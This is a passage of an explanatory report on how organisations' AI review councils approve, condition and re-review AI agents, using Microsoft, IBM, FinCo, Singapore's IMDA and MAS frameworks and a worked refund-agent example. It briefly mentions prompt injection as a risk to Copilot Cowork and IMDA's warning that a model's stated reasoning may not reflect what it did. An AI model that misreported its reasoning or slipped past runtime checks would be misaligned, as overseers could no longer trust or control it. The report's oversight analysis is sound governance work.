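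One board used to make all developers present their reports in person, but moved to asynchronous review because the meetings were too hard to schedule. Another kept the presentations and opened them to the organisation's other data scientists, which takes longer but gives more people a chance to spot mistakes. Seven interviewees said that people thought governance lost the organisation money by slowing development.

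Almost none of the interviewees could say whether their board was succeeding. Four in health and finance tracked figures such as the number of reviews, approvals or registered tools, but none could say what number would count as success. One finance board counted overdue findings, and the other used the absence of public failures as its measure. Two boards had not yet chosen a measure.

Most of these measures could improve while reviews got worse. A council that approves everything will have a high approval count, and one that finds fewer problems will have fewer overdue findings. Having no public failures might be luck. Board 3 had a better measure, the number of issues caught before deployment, although that number would also fall if developers learned to submit better proposals.

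Northeastern University suggests another method, giving the council test cases. A company could submit a proposal for an imaginary agent with a deliberate flaw, such as unnecessary permission to delete customer records, and see whether the council notices. None of the measures in Hadley's study used test cases.

Reviewers can lose their jobs when their work is measured poorly. One interviewee said that responsible AI staff are often among the first to be fired, because they look unproductive by the standards used for programmers. A council that prevents a failure has the same problem, because it has no incident to point to when executives ask what it has achieved.

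## How does a proposal move through review, and where do disputed cases go?

A proposal usually starts as a form, and the answers determine its risk tier. Specialists then check it before anyone approves it, sends it back or escalates it. At the one company whose process researchers have described in detail, staff went back to unapproved tools because reviews took too long.

### The form and the risk tier

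Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes how the company reviews AI that its own employees build and use. A team in the IT organisation registers a new system in an online portal while still designing it. The team enters a description of the system, the team's division, whether the project will use outside resources, and which "responsible AI champion" should review it. A champion is an employee in the same part of the company who knows the rules and acts as first reviewer. Some answers, such as a plan to publish the tool externally, trigger extra requirements.

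The sales department that wants the scheduling agent also fills in the form, so it has a reason to make the agent sound harmless. Factual questions leave less room for this. The security team can check the answer to "Can the agent email people outside the company without a person's approval?" against the agent's permissions, while "Is this agent high-risk?" lets the department judge its own proposal. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which employees answer a small set of factual questions and software automatically routes them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft added quality checks at the same time, presumably because one wrong answer could send a risky proposal down the light route.

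Other companies score proposals. McKinsey's *How financial institutions can improve their governance of gen AI* suggests giving each use of AI a 1, 3 or 5 on factors such as customer exposure and expected financial impact, with 1 as the lowest risk. McKinsey, a consultancy, offers no evidence that this method sorts proposals well. Averaging the scores could also hide a serious problem. An agent with a 5 for customer exposure and a 1 on four other factors would average only 1.8.

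Some categories of use determine how a proposal is handled. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) distinguishes "restricted uses", which carry specific limits, from "sensitive uses", which employees must report to a central Office of Responsible AI. Under the rules it described in 2026 for deploying other companies' AI applications, Microsoft prohibits restricted uses and reviews sensitive uses to determine whether they need more safeguards.

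### Who reviews which agents

Microsoft has hundreds of thousands of internal agents, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). A council that heard ten proposals a month would need more than 800 years to hear 100,000. At that scale, most agents have to be deployed without a hearing, and the routing rules determine which ones.

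Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, an undated guide to the company's internal agents, requires no advance review for simple agents that only retrieve and present information. Their access depends on what their creators can see, and the IT organisation responds if someone asks it to take one down. Custom agents for the company-wide catalogue need security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI reviews, plus one specific to the environment in which they were built.

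The scheduling agent would be hard to place under these rules. Microsoft says agents that write data or take actions need more review, but it lists the full set of reviews only for agents that employees want to publish widely. An agent that only five salespeople share might therefore get a lighter review, even if it can write to every customer.

Reviewers can also come from outside management. Microsoft's Employee Self-Service Agent answers questions about IT, human resources and facilities, and can access sensitive personal information. It needed an additional review by European works councils, which represent employees. An agent that reads staff calendars could raise a similar concern.

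### Specialist checks, conditions and re-review

Microsoft requires a second, much more thorough stage, called a release assessment, before an internal system goes live. The project team documents the data the system will use, the harms it might cause and how the team has reduced them. Experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security, privacy and other teams review sensitive uses and projects that include generative AI. Most new agents would count as generative AI projects because they run on language models.

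If the company is buying an agent, its procurement staff also have to examine the vendor. McKinsey recommends background checks on the vendor, technical reviews of the underlying models and protections in the contract. For the scheduling agent, one useful protection would be a clause requiring the vendor to warn the company before replacing the model.

The order of the checks can matter as much as their length. Suppose security needs two weeks, privacy three, legal four and procurement five. If each team waits for the one before it, the checks take 14 weeks, but if all four start together, they take five. However, legal may then spend four weeks on an agent that security would have rejected in two. Teams can also make incompatible demands. Privacy might want the agent's logs deleted after a month, while security wants to keep them for a year to investigate incidents. Somebody has to settle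 that before the council can approve the agent, which is a good reason to have both teams in the same meeting.

Microsoft's review of Copilot Cowork shows what conditions on an agent can look like. Microsoft sells Cowork as a product, but it does much the same job as the scheduling agent, since it can send emails and manage calendars. It qualified for a sensitive-use review because it acts as an agent. Reviewers and Microsoft's testing team identified prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy among the main risks. Microsoft reports that the developers then added safeguards. Cowork can access only what its user can access, and it must ask before it sends or modifies content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions.

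A council would need to examine that exception closely. If a salesperson tells the agent to "email all my customers about the new prices", the instruction could count as permission for hundreds of messages. Microsoft also limited Cowork's first release, in late March 2026, and made it generally available in June.

Microsoft has used both dates and events to trigger re-review. An earlier version of its internal standard, since rewritten, required teams to check their systems against the definitions of sensitive and restricted uses at least once a year. For internal agents, Microsoft also uses changes in ownership as a trigger. It deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves, and it requires teams to keep confirming that they are accountable for their agents. In the company's experience, agents tend to fall out of compliance when new policies, metrics or deadlines come in.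 A change in the rules can be as good a reason for re-review as a change in the agent.

### The FinCo case

In *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a March 2026 briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet give the most detailed account of a review process going wrong. In 2025 they interviewed 17 leaders at a global financial services company, which they call FinCo to protect its identity.

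When generative AI took off in late 2022, FinCo's employees quickly began using unapproved tools to draft client messages, summarise reports and write marketing copy. Executives feared data breaches and regulatory violations. In response, the data, IT and ethics units agreed on principles, including privacy by design and no automated decision-making. The board asked for a comprehensive AI policy, which took close to a year and involved hundreds of people. FinCo also built FinGPT, a secure internal platform where employees could experiment with approved language models.

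FinCo set up AI Review Committees, with members from several departments, to review individual proposals. Regional committees met monthly to consider proposals rated low or medium risk, and a corporate committee met quarterly to consider those rated high risk.

A year later, innovation had stopped. The policy was already out of date when FinCo finished it, and low-risk proposals were delayed for months. One low-risk agent prototype that involved no sensitive data took six months to approve. Employees needed permission from the legal team and a committee to use FinGPT, even though the platform already blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal information.

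Besides the problems with the committees, risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each ran their own assessments with their own criteria, and nobody coordinated them. Business sponsors also found that committee members who focused on risk consistently outnumbered those who argued for new opportunities.

Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and vendors pitched AI products directly to business leaders who had made no progress through official channels. Shadow AI became more widespread than before. The board of directors then ordered an urgent redesign of the whole approach. Van der Meulen and colleagues report no results from the redesign.

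FinCo is one company, and because it is anonymous, nobody else can check the account. The researchers don't report how many proposals the committees heard or how much unapproved use there was. Shadow AI might have spread anyway, since generative AI was becoming more capable and popular everywhere. The researchers also don't say whether the committees caught anything serious, which matters when weighing the delays against the benefits. Still, it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify a six-month delay for a low-risk prototype with no sensitive data.

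### How a queue grows

Monthly meetings alone can't explain a six-month wait, because if a committee heard every proposal at its next meeting, nobody would wait more than a month. The prototype may have gone back for changes or been delayed by another department's checks. A wait that long can also build up if the committee receives slightly more proposals each month than it can hear.

Suppose a council meets at the end of each month and has time for ten proposals, but fourteen arrive every month. It hears them in order of arrival and settles each one in a single hearing, and nobody withdraws a proposal. The backlog grows by four each month, so after *n* meetings, 4*n* proposals are waiting.

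| Meetings held so far | Proposals left waiting | When the next fourteen proposals are heard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | First or second meeting after they arrive |
| 6 | 24 | Third or fourth |
| 12 | 48 | Fifth, sixth or seventh |
| 24 | 96 | Tenth or eleventh |

After a year, a new proposal waits about five or six months, and the wait grows by about 12 days every month, even though nobody has become slower or stricter. These numbers are invented, and FinCo's could have been quite different, but they show how a process that seems fine in its first few months can be close to useless after a year.

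Sending proposals back makes the queue longer. If one proposal in five needs a second hearing, a council with ten slots a month can settle only about eight new proposals, so it would fall behind if it received nine. Returns delay proposals more when meetings are rare. On a quarterly committee like FinCo's, a proposal sent back twice takes at least six months longer.

Hearing low-risk proposals first mostly shifts the delay to riskier ones, some of which may be the company's most valuable projects. Suppose seven of the fourteen monthly proposals are low-risk and the council always takes them first. Only three slots remain each month for the other seven. After a year, 48 riskier proposals are waiting, and at three a month the last of them will wait 16 months.

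Adding four slots a month would stop the queue from growing, but it wouldn't clear the 48 proposals already in it. A new proposal would still wait more than three months. Letting low-risk proposals go ahead without a hearing works better. Suppose the company makes this change after a year, and half of the 48 waiting proposals are low-risk. The queue would drop to 24 at once. Seven proposals would then arrive each month for ten slots, so the council would clear the backlog in eight months.

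In practice, queues rarely grow forever, because people give up. The resulting drop in waiting proposals would look like an improvement on a chart even if the sales department had given up on the council and was running its scheduling agent without review. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend tracking the time to a decision alongside the number of incidents. A company could also ask the teams behind withdrawn proposals what they did next.

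### What other companies did

Another highly regulated organisation that van der Meulen and colleagues studied sends only some of its proposals to a committee. It sorts them into three tiers:

- High-risk projects get full committee oversight.
- Mid-tier projects can go ahead on self-service platforms where the company has already set the controls.
- Low-risk projects can go ahead without further permission if the team uses approved tools.

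Staff route projects using simple intake forms, which reviewers can read without a meeting. The organisation later checks whether each project's risk has changed, which it calls a "look back". One of its leaders described revisiting a project after twelve months if it "really grows legs". The organisation also merged or closed committees that were no longer needed.

The researchers suggest pre-approved categories as another way to keep low-risk proposals away from a committee. For example, a council could approve all scheduling agents that read calendars, draft invitations and cannot contact anyone outside the company. The sales department could then start using a drafting agent immediately and ask for a hearing only if it wanted the agent to send messages. However, a mistake in a category affects every agent in it, not just one. Teams may also describe their projects to fit a category, so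 someone needs to check a sample of the projects.

Controls built into a platform can replace some of these checks. A healthcare organisation routed its staff's use of language models through software that logs every interaction, looks for fabricated content and filters out policy violations. Reviewers can then monitor use and step in when necessary, instead of requiring advance permission for everything. This suits a chatbot better than an agent that can delete records or send messages, because an alert may arrive after the damage is done. The platform would have to block such actions or hold them until a person approves.

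A third organisation, also in financial services, put a risk officer on its data platform teams from the first day. The officer attended all operations meetings and linked the teams directly to the legal and audit functions. The platform later passed a full audit with no findings. That is encouraging, although an officer who works closely with a team for months may find it harder to object to its plans.

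Look-backs also take reviewers' time. A council that approves 120 proposals a year and rehears each one after twelve months would need 120 extra hearing slots in the second year. If it had ten slots a month, none would be left for new proposals. Most look-backs therefore have to be short written checks, with a hearing only when the agent has gained users, permissions or a new purpose.

These examples show that other arrangements exist, but not which works best, because the researchers did not compare the organisations' incident rates or waiting times with FinCo's. The researchers also had reason to choose examples that supported their argument for lighter governance.

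### Two figures that do not come from FinCo

The briefing includes two results from van der Meulen's earlier research, *Realizing Decentralized Economies of Scale* (2023), which readers could easily attribute to FinCo's redesign. Organisations with well-developed "minimum viable policy" practices halved their average time for complex decisions, and their teams identified new opportunities at three times the rate of others.

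That research used a 2022 survey of 342 organisational leaders about how companies distribute decisions among teams. The practices included removing excessive policies and giving teams a few broad principles. The survey was not about AI review councils, and it took place years before FinCo's board ordered its redesign. It also can't show that the practices caused the faster decisions, since a well-run company may be both quicker and more willing to trust its teams.

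*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* gives the two figures soon after the FinCo story, to support extending the older idea to AI. Burnham's summary for MIT's business school, *Balance AI innovation and risk with 'minimum viable governance'*, correctly links them to minimum viable policy, but gives them directly after introducing the new approach and mentions neither the survey nor FinCo. A hurried reader could conclude that companies had tried lighter AI governance and doubled their speed.

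### Where disputed cases go

Microsoft and IBM have both published their escalation paths. At each company, a case starts with someone close to the business and can rise to a central group, with senior executives above it. The companies differ in who can start the process and in how clearly they state who makes the final decision.

Microsoft's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* explains how the company handles sensitive uses of AI, whether for customers or for its own staff. Any employee who thinks a project is sensitive can report it through a central tool, which passes the report to the local champion. The champion gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and looks for guidance in similar past cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the champion takes it to a specialist working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory committee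 on AI. The case can then go to the full committee, which advises the senior leadership team. Senior leaders make the final decision on novel, high-impact cases.

Microsoft's module is undated, so the upper part of this path may have changed since it was written. Microsoft's 2026 report describes a sensitive-uses team that works with its Office of Responsible AI and handled more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, or almost nine a week. That is far too many for a committee that meets monthly. More than 30 percent of the cases concerned agents or related uses. The report also describes a Responsible AI Council of senior executives that holds quarterly oversight meetings, which would be a slow way to settle individual disputes.

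In a worked example from the module, a law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee reported all three uses, and the champion and the Office of Responsible AI sent them to the working group.

The group decided on each use separately. It refused to support the use in traffic stops because neither the technology nor the safeguards were mature enough to deal with the harm from mistakes. It allowed a proof of concept for the two prison uses, with conditions. People had to keep appropriate control, and the customer had to train its staff, exchange feedback with Microsoft, and talk to Microsoft again before any wider use.

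A council could split the scheduling agent in the same way, although this case was a customer's project and not an agent. If the security specialist objects only to messages that go outside the company, the council can approve the agent for internal meetings now and escalate the rest. Senior executives then have a smaller dispute to settle, and the sales department can use the agent internally while it waits.

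At IBM, a proposal starts with "focal points", representatives of each business unit who are trained in AI ethics. According to IBM's review of the system's first five years (IBM, 2024), focal points identify concerns, reduce the risks of individual projects and forward cases to the AI Ethics Board when necessary. The assessment covers the data behind the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later put it to an unintended harmful use. A Policy Advisory Committee of senior leaders oversees the board, which IBM has since renamed the Responsible Technology Board.

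A focal point who sees no problem can keep a case from reaching IBM's board. Focal points know their business unit well, but they also work for it and may not want to delay a colleague's launch. Microsoft's champions have a similar conflict, but employees' reports there go through a central tool first, so there should be a record even if a champion dismisses one.

It is also less clear who makes the final decision at IBM. The company describes the board's mission as "governance and decision-making", but its *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* describes a team that "defines, maintains and advises about" the company's policies and practices. The committee above the board helps set IBM's strategy and risk tolerance, but that doesn't establish whether the committee can reverse the board's decision about a particular agent.

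Neither company's published account describes a way to appeal a refusal. A team can in principle revise and resubmit its proposal, but that only helps if the team accepts the objection. If the sales department thinks the council misunderstood how its agent works, it needs someone else to review the same proposal.

The head of sales may be able to get a second hearing by talking to the chief executive, while a security specialist who loses a vote probably has less access. Without a written procedure, second hearings are therefore likely to favour whoever has better access to senior executives, which in most disputes will be the side that wants to deploy. A company could let both sides appeal to the same named executive, within a fixed time and with written reasons. It would also need a rule on whether the agent can run during an appeal, since a harmful agent could otherwise keep doing damage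 for months.

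## What do reviewers ask about an agent?

Reviewers need to know what an agent is for, what it can access, how much harm it could do before someone noticed, and what happens if it changes after approval. These concerns break down into twelve criteria: purpose and owner, data, actions, reversibility, spending or volume limits, identity, human approval, test results, logging, shutdown, supplier terms, and triggers for re-review. IMDA recommends some form of all twelve. Companies have collectively described using most of them, but each company usually describes only a few.

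### Recommended criteria and criteria in use

Singapore's digital ministry announced IMDA's framework in January 2026 as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA added company case studies in May. The companies supplied these accounts themselves, and most describe the controls around an agent but include little about what a council asked before approving it.

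In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published another framework with banks and technology firms, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Under SAFR, software checks every action an agent proposes before the action takes effect. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), the software first verifies the agent's identity against a register. It then compares the action with the institution's rules and blocks it, passes it to a person, carries it out, or lets it proceed under observation. A log records each decision.

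A council could use such a system to enforce the conditions on its approvals. For example, the condition "A person must approve refunds over $100" would become a software rule that staff cannot forget or skip. SAFR is only a proposal. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS has not committed to making it mandatory.

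MAS also led Project MindForge, in which banks, insurers and technology companies wrote an AI risk management toolkit. MAS released it in March 2026 with a supplement of case studies from financial firms, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Linklaters, another law firm, lists the 17 considerations in the project's handbook for executives, which include testing before deployment, checks on suppliers, monitoring, contingency plans and change management. They apply to all kinds of AI, and none specifically concerns an agent's permissions or credentials.

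*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) is one of the few accounts that show what a committee writes down. It draws on interviews with people at seven organisations, including Barclays, Microsoft and Nasdaq, between 2022 and 2025. At one global bank, an AI use-case committee recorded the risk tier of each use it approved, the controls required for that tier, and who could approve changes to the model and under what conditions. The bank built these requirements into its credit-approval systems so that the staff who manage client relationships could not bypass them. An exception needed explicit sign-off from both the business and the risk function. The bank's examples are lending models, though, and they don't show how the committee would judge an agent's access to tools.

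### Purpose, owner and data

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. It would read a customer's request, look up the order, check the returns policy and pay the money back. It would issue 4,000 refunds a day, worth $60 each on average. (All the figures for the refund agent are invented.)

A reviewer should ask why the task needs an agent at all. IMDA points out that fixed workflows suit some tasks better. If the retailer refunds every unworn item that comes back within 30 days, ordinary software could handle most requests and would apply the rule the same way every time. The department could respond with a sample of recent requests that shows how many need judgement, for example because the customer says the parcel arrived damaged.

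The proposal also needs a named owner with the authority to pause the agent. PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft research for internal reports, has a "use case owner" who is accountable for whether the use is appropriate and whether people oversee it properly. Its technology risk team advises on controls, another team builds and monitors the system, and the staff who use a draft must check it. Naming a department instead of a person would be weaker evidence of ownership, because everyone in it could assume a colleague was watching the agent.

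Reviewers need a list of all the data the agent can read and a test of whether it can reach any other data. The property company City Developments had a consultancy, Knovel Engineering, run such a test on an internal agent system. Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. It held long conversations from each account and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas the account should not have been able to see. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

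Keeping sensitive data away from the agent is safer still. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has a payroll agent that never receives salaries or bank account numbers. Protected hardware does the calculations and returns only reference codes to the agent. The refund agent could work similarly, since it must identify the payment to refund but doesn't need the card number.

Even an agent with the right access can share more information than it should. When Google and Singapore government agencies tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, it included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases. A reviewer should therefore check what the refund agent writes to customers and suppliers as well as what it reads.

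Most companies seem reluctant to give agents broad access to sensitive data. In a survey of 500 enterprises by the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS, only 12 percent were comfortable doing so, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026).

### Actions, and whether anyone can undo them

Reviewers should see the permissions on each of the agent's tools, not just a list of the tools, because one tool can permit many actions. A connection to the payment system might let the refund agent issue refunds, change customers' card details and create discount codes. The agent should have only the permissions it needs, a principle called least privilege. If it can send money only to the card that paid for the order, nobody can talk it into paying a different one.

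OCBC, a Singapore bank, took part in MindForge, according to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, uses agents to read tax filings, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth. The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, each does a narrow task, and people make all decisions about the client.

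The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. It is building software to enforce its rules at runtime and will not enable the higher levels until that software is in place. By default, MSD also lets agents that come with other companies' software work only within that software. The supplier will have tested its agent there, but perhaps not on tasks that also involve MSD's other systems.

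In the Infosys and HfS survey, almost 60 percent of enterprises said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks. Infosys and HfS interpret this as companies choosing reliability over reach, but some may not have found harder work that an agent does well.

When Dayos, which sells business automation, replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent, it asked how bad a mistake would be for each type of request, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

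The refund agent is harder to classify because a refund can't always be reversed. The retailer could charge the customer again, but some cards will have expired and some customers will dispute the charge. The best evidence would be how much money the retailer has recovered from past mistaken refunds.

### Spending limits, volume limits and the cost of a mistake

Before each monthly payroll run, Terminal 3's human resources director limits the total transfer to base salaries plus a margin. IMDA also recommends rate limits, which cap how often an agent can use a tool.

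If the agent gets 1 percent of its refunds wrong, it pays 40 wrong refunds a day, worth $2,400 in total. If the retailer takes three days to notice, it loses $7,200, assuming that it recovers none of the money and that the errors stop as soon as someone notices them.

The effect of a refund limit depends on how large the refunds are. Suppose nine in ten refunds are for $20 and one in ten is for $420, which gives the average of $60. Suppose also that the wrong refunds have the same mix. The retailer could require a person to approve every refund over $100. If that person catches every mistake in the $420 refunds, the only wrong refunds that go out are the $20 ones.

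| Version of the refund agent | Wrong refunds paid per day | Loss before anyone notices |
|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 40 | $7,200 |
| Accuracy rises from 99 to 99.2 percent | 32 | $5,760 |
| Staff notice errors after one day | 40 | $2,400 |
| A person approves refunds over $100 | 36 | $2,160 |
| Approval over $100, and staff notice after one day | 36 | $720 |

The gain in accuracy saves $1,440, while the refund limit saves $5,040. The agent would have to be right 99.7 percent of the time to save as much through accuracy alone. Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, similarly writes in *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) that the implications of agents in finance depend on their access and the controls around them, as well as on the model's capability.

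With the limit, someone has to look at 400 refunds a day, which takes more than 13 hours at two minutes each. People who approve hundreds of requests also miss things. If they caught only half of the large mistakes, the loss would be $4,680, which is still less than with the more accurate agent.

Volume limits matter most when something goes badly wrong. If a faulty update made the agent pay 4,000 unjustified refunds a day on top of the usual ones, the retailer would lose $720,000 in three days. A cap that pauses the agent at 5,000 refunds a day would stop it after about 2,500 unjustified refunds, or $150,000. An hourly cap works better. If refunds arrive evenly around the clock, the agent normally pays about 167 an hour, so a cap of 250 would pause it within the first hour, after about 125 unjustified refunds worth $7,500. However, a busy hour after a holiday could also reach the cap, and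 customers with valid claims would have to wait.

These calculations leave out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. Refund limits and volume caps don't help them, but better accuracy would. The department should therefore report wrong payments and wrong refusals separately.

### Identity and human approval

An agent should have its own credentials. If the refund agent used an employee's login, the payment records would show the employee issuing 4,000 refunds in a day, and nobody could block the agent without locking out the employee too. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity, tying it to a person or department, and recording whether the agent acts independently or on someone's behalf. Users also shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The department could satisfy a reviewer by showing the agent's entry in a central register, with its owner,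 permissions and credential expiry date.

Before each payroll run at Terminal 3, the human resources director issues a credential that covers only that month and limits which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer. IMDA acknowledges that many identity systems can't yet handle more complicated cases, such as an agent that acts for several people with different permissions or creates other agents to help it.

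IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, and letting users add their own requirements. It also recommends blocking an action by default if no approver is available. For the refund agent, unusual behaviour might include a third refund to the same customer in a week.

The Chinese technology company Tencent varies how long approvals last for its coding assistant. The assistant can read files without asking. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a particular command in a project is permanent. The assistant can be made to ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. Without that exception, a permanent approval could cover actions the user never had in mind.

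An approval step is useful only if staff have time to review the cases they receive. The stock exchange operator Nasdaq uses AI to watch for market manipulation, and Lanzolla and colleagues report that the system can generate hundreds of high-risk alerts per second. Teams of compliance officers, data scientists and market specialists review flagged activity, but a surge can overwhelm them. At one minute each, 200 alerts would take one person more than three hours. The Nasdaq system is not described as an agent, but a refund agent that sent every doubtful case to staff could cause the same problem.

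Reviewers also need to know who acts on a warning. At another bank that Lanzolla and colleagues studied, the main problem with an AI fraud detection system was handoffs between teams, not wrong predictions. Some alerts went to the wrong team, and others stayed open because nobody was clearly responsible for the next step. Customer service staff sometimes contacted clients about alerts that fraud analysts had not yet checked. The bank mapped the process step by step, reassigned responsibilities and set standard rules for closing, investigating or escalating an alert. A council could ask for a similar map before approving an agent.

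### Test results

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes whole tasks, follows company policy, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors. It also advises repeating each test several times, because an agent may respond differently to identical inputs. One of Lanzolla's banks found that small changes in the inputs to an early credit-limit model could shift its decisions unexpectedly. The retailer could check for this by describing one damaged parcel in ten ways and comparing the results.

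One organisation in the study tested each new model for assessing loans to mid-sized businesses on 100 existing client files. Relationship managers compared the model's recommendations with their own judgements. When the two differed, the developers investigated whether the model had found something real or learned a quirk of the data. The model went live only once the level of agreement was acceptable and the organisation understood the disagreements.

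That is a good way to find out why a system makes mistakes, but 100 cases are too few to measure rare ones. An agent that is wrong 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes in 100 cases. Even an agent that is wrong 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance. The retailer would need to test each version on roughly 35,000 refunds to have a good chance of confirming the improvement from 99 to 99.2 percent.

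A refund limit is much easier to check. A tester can ask for a refund of $101 and see whether the software holds it for approval. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, includes this kind of test, in which staff attempt forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work. A council can therefore be much more confident in a firm limit than in a small gain in accuracy, which is another reason to prefer the limit.

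### Logs and shutdown

A useful log lets someone reconstruct a decision. A reviewer could pick one of the refund agent's test payments and ask the department to show the customer's request, the order, the policy that applied, the agent's action and the name of anyone who approved it. SAFR's log also records the rules the software applied and makes tampering evident. Nasdaq's records cover the original alert, the supporting data, the human decision and any later change to the model.

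An agent's explanation of its actions is weaker evidence than a record of them. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what it did. For example, a record that the agent paid $420 to a particular card is more reliable than the agent's statement that the customer qualified.

Somebody also has to read the logs. Dayos has a reviewer audit a sample of its helpdesk agent's automatic actions "biweekly". If that means every two weeks, the same schedule at the retailer could let errors continue for 14 days, at a cost of $33,600. The schedule makes more sense for Dayos, where someone can undo any of the automatic actions.

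Reviewers need to know who can shut the agent down, how quickly, and who would do its work afterwards. If staff needed five minutes per refund, 4,000 refunds a day would take more than 40 people working eight-hour days. A retailer that had moved those people to other jobs might hesitate to switch off a faulty agent. IMDA adds that staff can lose the skills to do the work manually. A timed drill would be better evidence than a written plan, especially if it included refunds the agent had started but not finished.

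None of IMDA's company examples describes such a drill. Cyber Sierra, which uses agents to fill in security questionnaires, ends a task if the answer fails its checks after three attempts, but the agent keeps running. Sharda Tickoo, a manager at the security company TrendAI, told Business Standard that the bigger challenge was containing the damage from a wrong decision, and that a kill switch should be the last line of defence. The refund example supports this view, because a volume cap can pause the agent before anyone notices a problem.

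### Supplier terms

If the retailer buys the agent, it may not know how the agent works or when it changes. Fintech News Singapore gives the example of a software patch that a supplier rolls out automatically. The patch might create security or reputational risks without the customer's knowledge, and the contract has no specific terms covering it.

IMDA recommends that the contract with the supplier set out who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It also suggests asking suppliers for logs of the agent's actions and for access keys that cover only what the agent needs. If a supplier can't provide these, the company can choose another one, build its own agent, or give the agent less sensitive work. For the refund agent, reviewers should also check that the contract gives the retailer time to test a new version before it replaces the old one, and that it includes a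 clause on who pays for wrong refunds.

SAFR offers some protection where the supplier won't change its product. Fintech News Singapore reports that an institution can put a gateway between an existing agent and the systems it acts on, so that the checks don't depend on the agent's design. However, the gateway can only check actions that pass through it, so an agent that ran entirely on the supplier's own systems could avoid it.

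### When the approved agent changes

The hardest problem is that the agent configuration a council approves can change the day after the meeting. The council should therefore record the exact model, prompt, tools, permissions, data sources and limits it approved, so that people can later check whether the agent in use is the same one.

The triggers that IMDA suggests for a new review fall into four kinds:

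- Technical triggers include a new model or a change to a tool.
- Environmental triggers include a change in the business around the agent.
- Performance triggers include unusual behaviour or worse results.
- Regulatory triggers include new compliance requirements.

Changes in an agent's environment are easy to miss because nobody has touched the agent. The retailer might shorten its returns period, or customers might discover a phrase that gets claims approved. IMDA also describes how two agents can conflict, for example when a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and another blocks refunds above a threshold to protect revenue. Each might have passed its own review before anyone connected them. A council could ask owners to report new connections between agents, even when neither agent changes.

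Some companies assign responsibility for changes in advance. At PwC Singapore, the team that builds the report-drafting system also watches for changes to the model and manages updates. The global bank's committee also records who may approve a change. Lanzolla and colleagues don't report how often anyone requested a change or how the bank treated small ones.

Freezing the configuration would avoid many re-reviews, but suppliers withdraw old models, and an agent that never changes will miss security fixes. The retailer could instead rerun a standard set of tests after every change and call a full review only if the results got noticeably worse. This could miss a gradual decline. If only a rise of 0.2 percentage points over the previous version triggers a review, ten changes in a row that each add 0.1 points would never trigger one, but they would double the error rate to 2 percent and the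 three-day loss to $14,400. Also comparing each new version with the one that the council approved would catch the decline at the second change, provided that the test set was large enough.

Runtime checks avoid part of the problem because they apply to whatever the agent tries to do, whichever model it runs on. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) treats this as SAFR's central insight, since even a perfectly assessed model can break the rules once it is in use. But software can only enforce the rules that someone has written. A $20 refund to a customer who doesn't qualify could satisfy every rule about amount, card and volume. The rules can also change. If someone in the refunds department made a one-line edit raising the approval limit from $100 to $500, no refund in the example would need a person's approval. The expected loss would go back up from $2,160 to $7,200, with no change in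 the agent's accuracy.

A workable approval could therefore state which changes the department may make alone. The refunds team might be allowed to reword customer messages, as long as the agent passes its tests again. A new model could go to a specialist for retesting, while a higher refund limit, a new tool or access to more data would go back to the council. The council would have to choose carefully which changes come back to it, because each one takes a slot from a new proposal.

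## Do councils stop deployments or mostly document them?

Councils probably change far more deployments than they refuse. Nobody can say how often they do either, because organisations that publish review counts mostly leave out the results, and none of the counts below shows what happened to agents. Interviews and a supervisor's findings suggest that formal rules often have little effect on what staff do. But the FinCo case shows that a council can hold up harmless projects for months.

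### What organisations have counted

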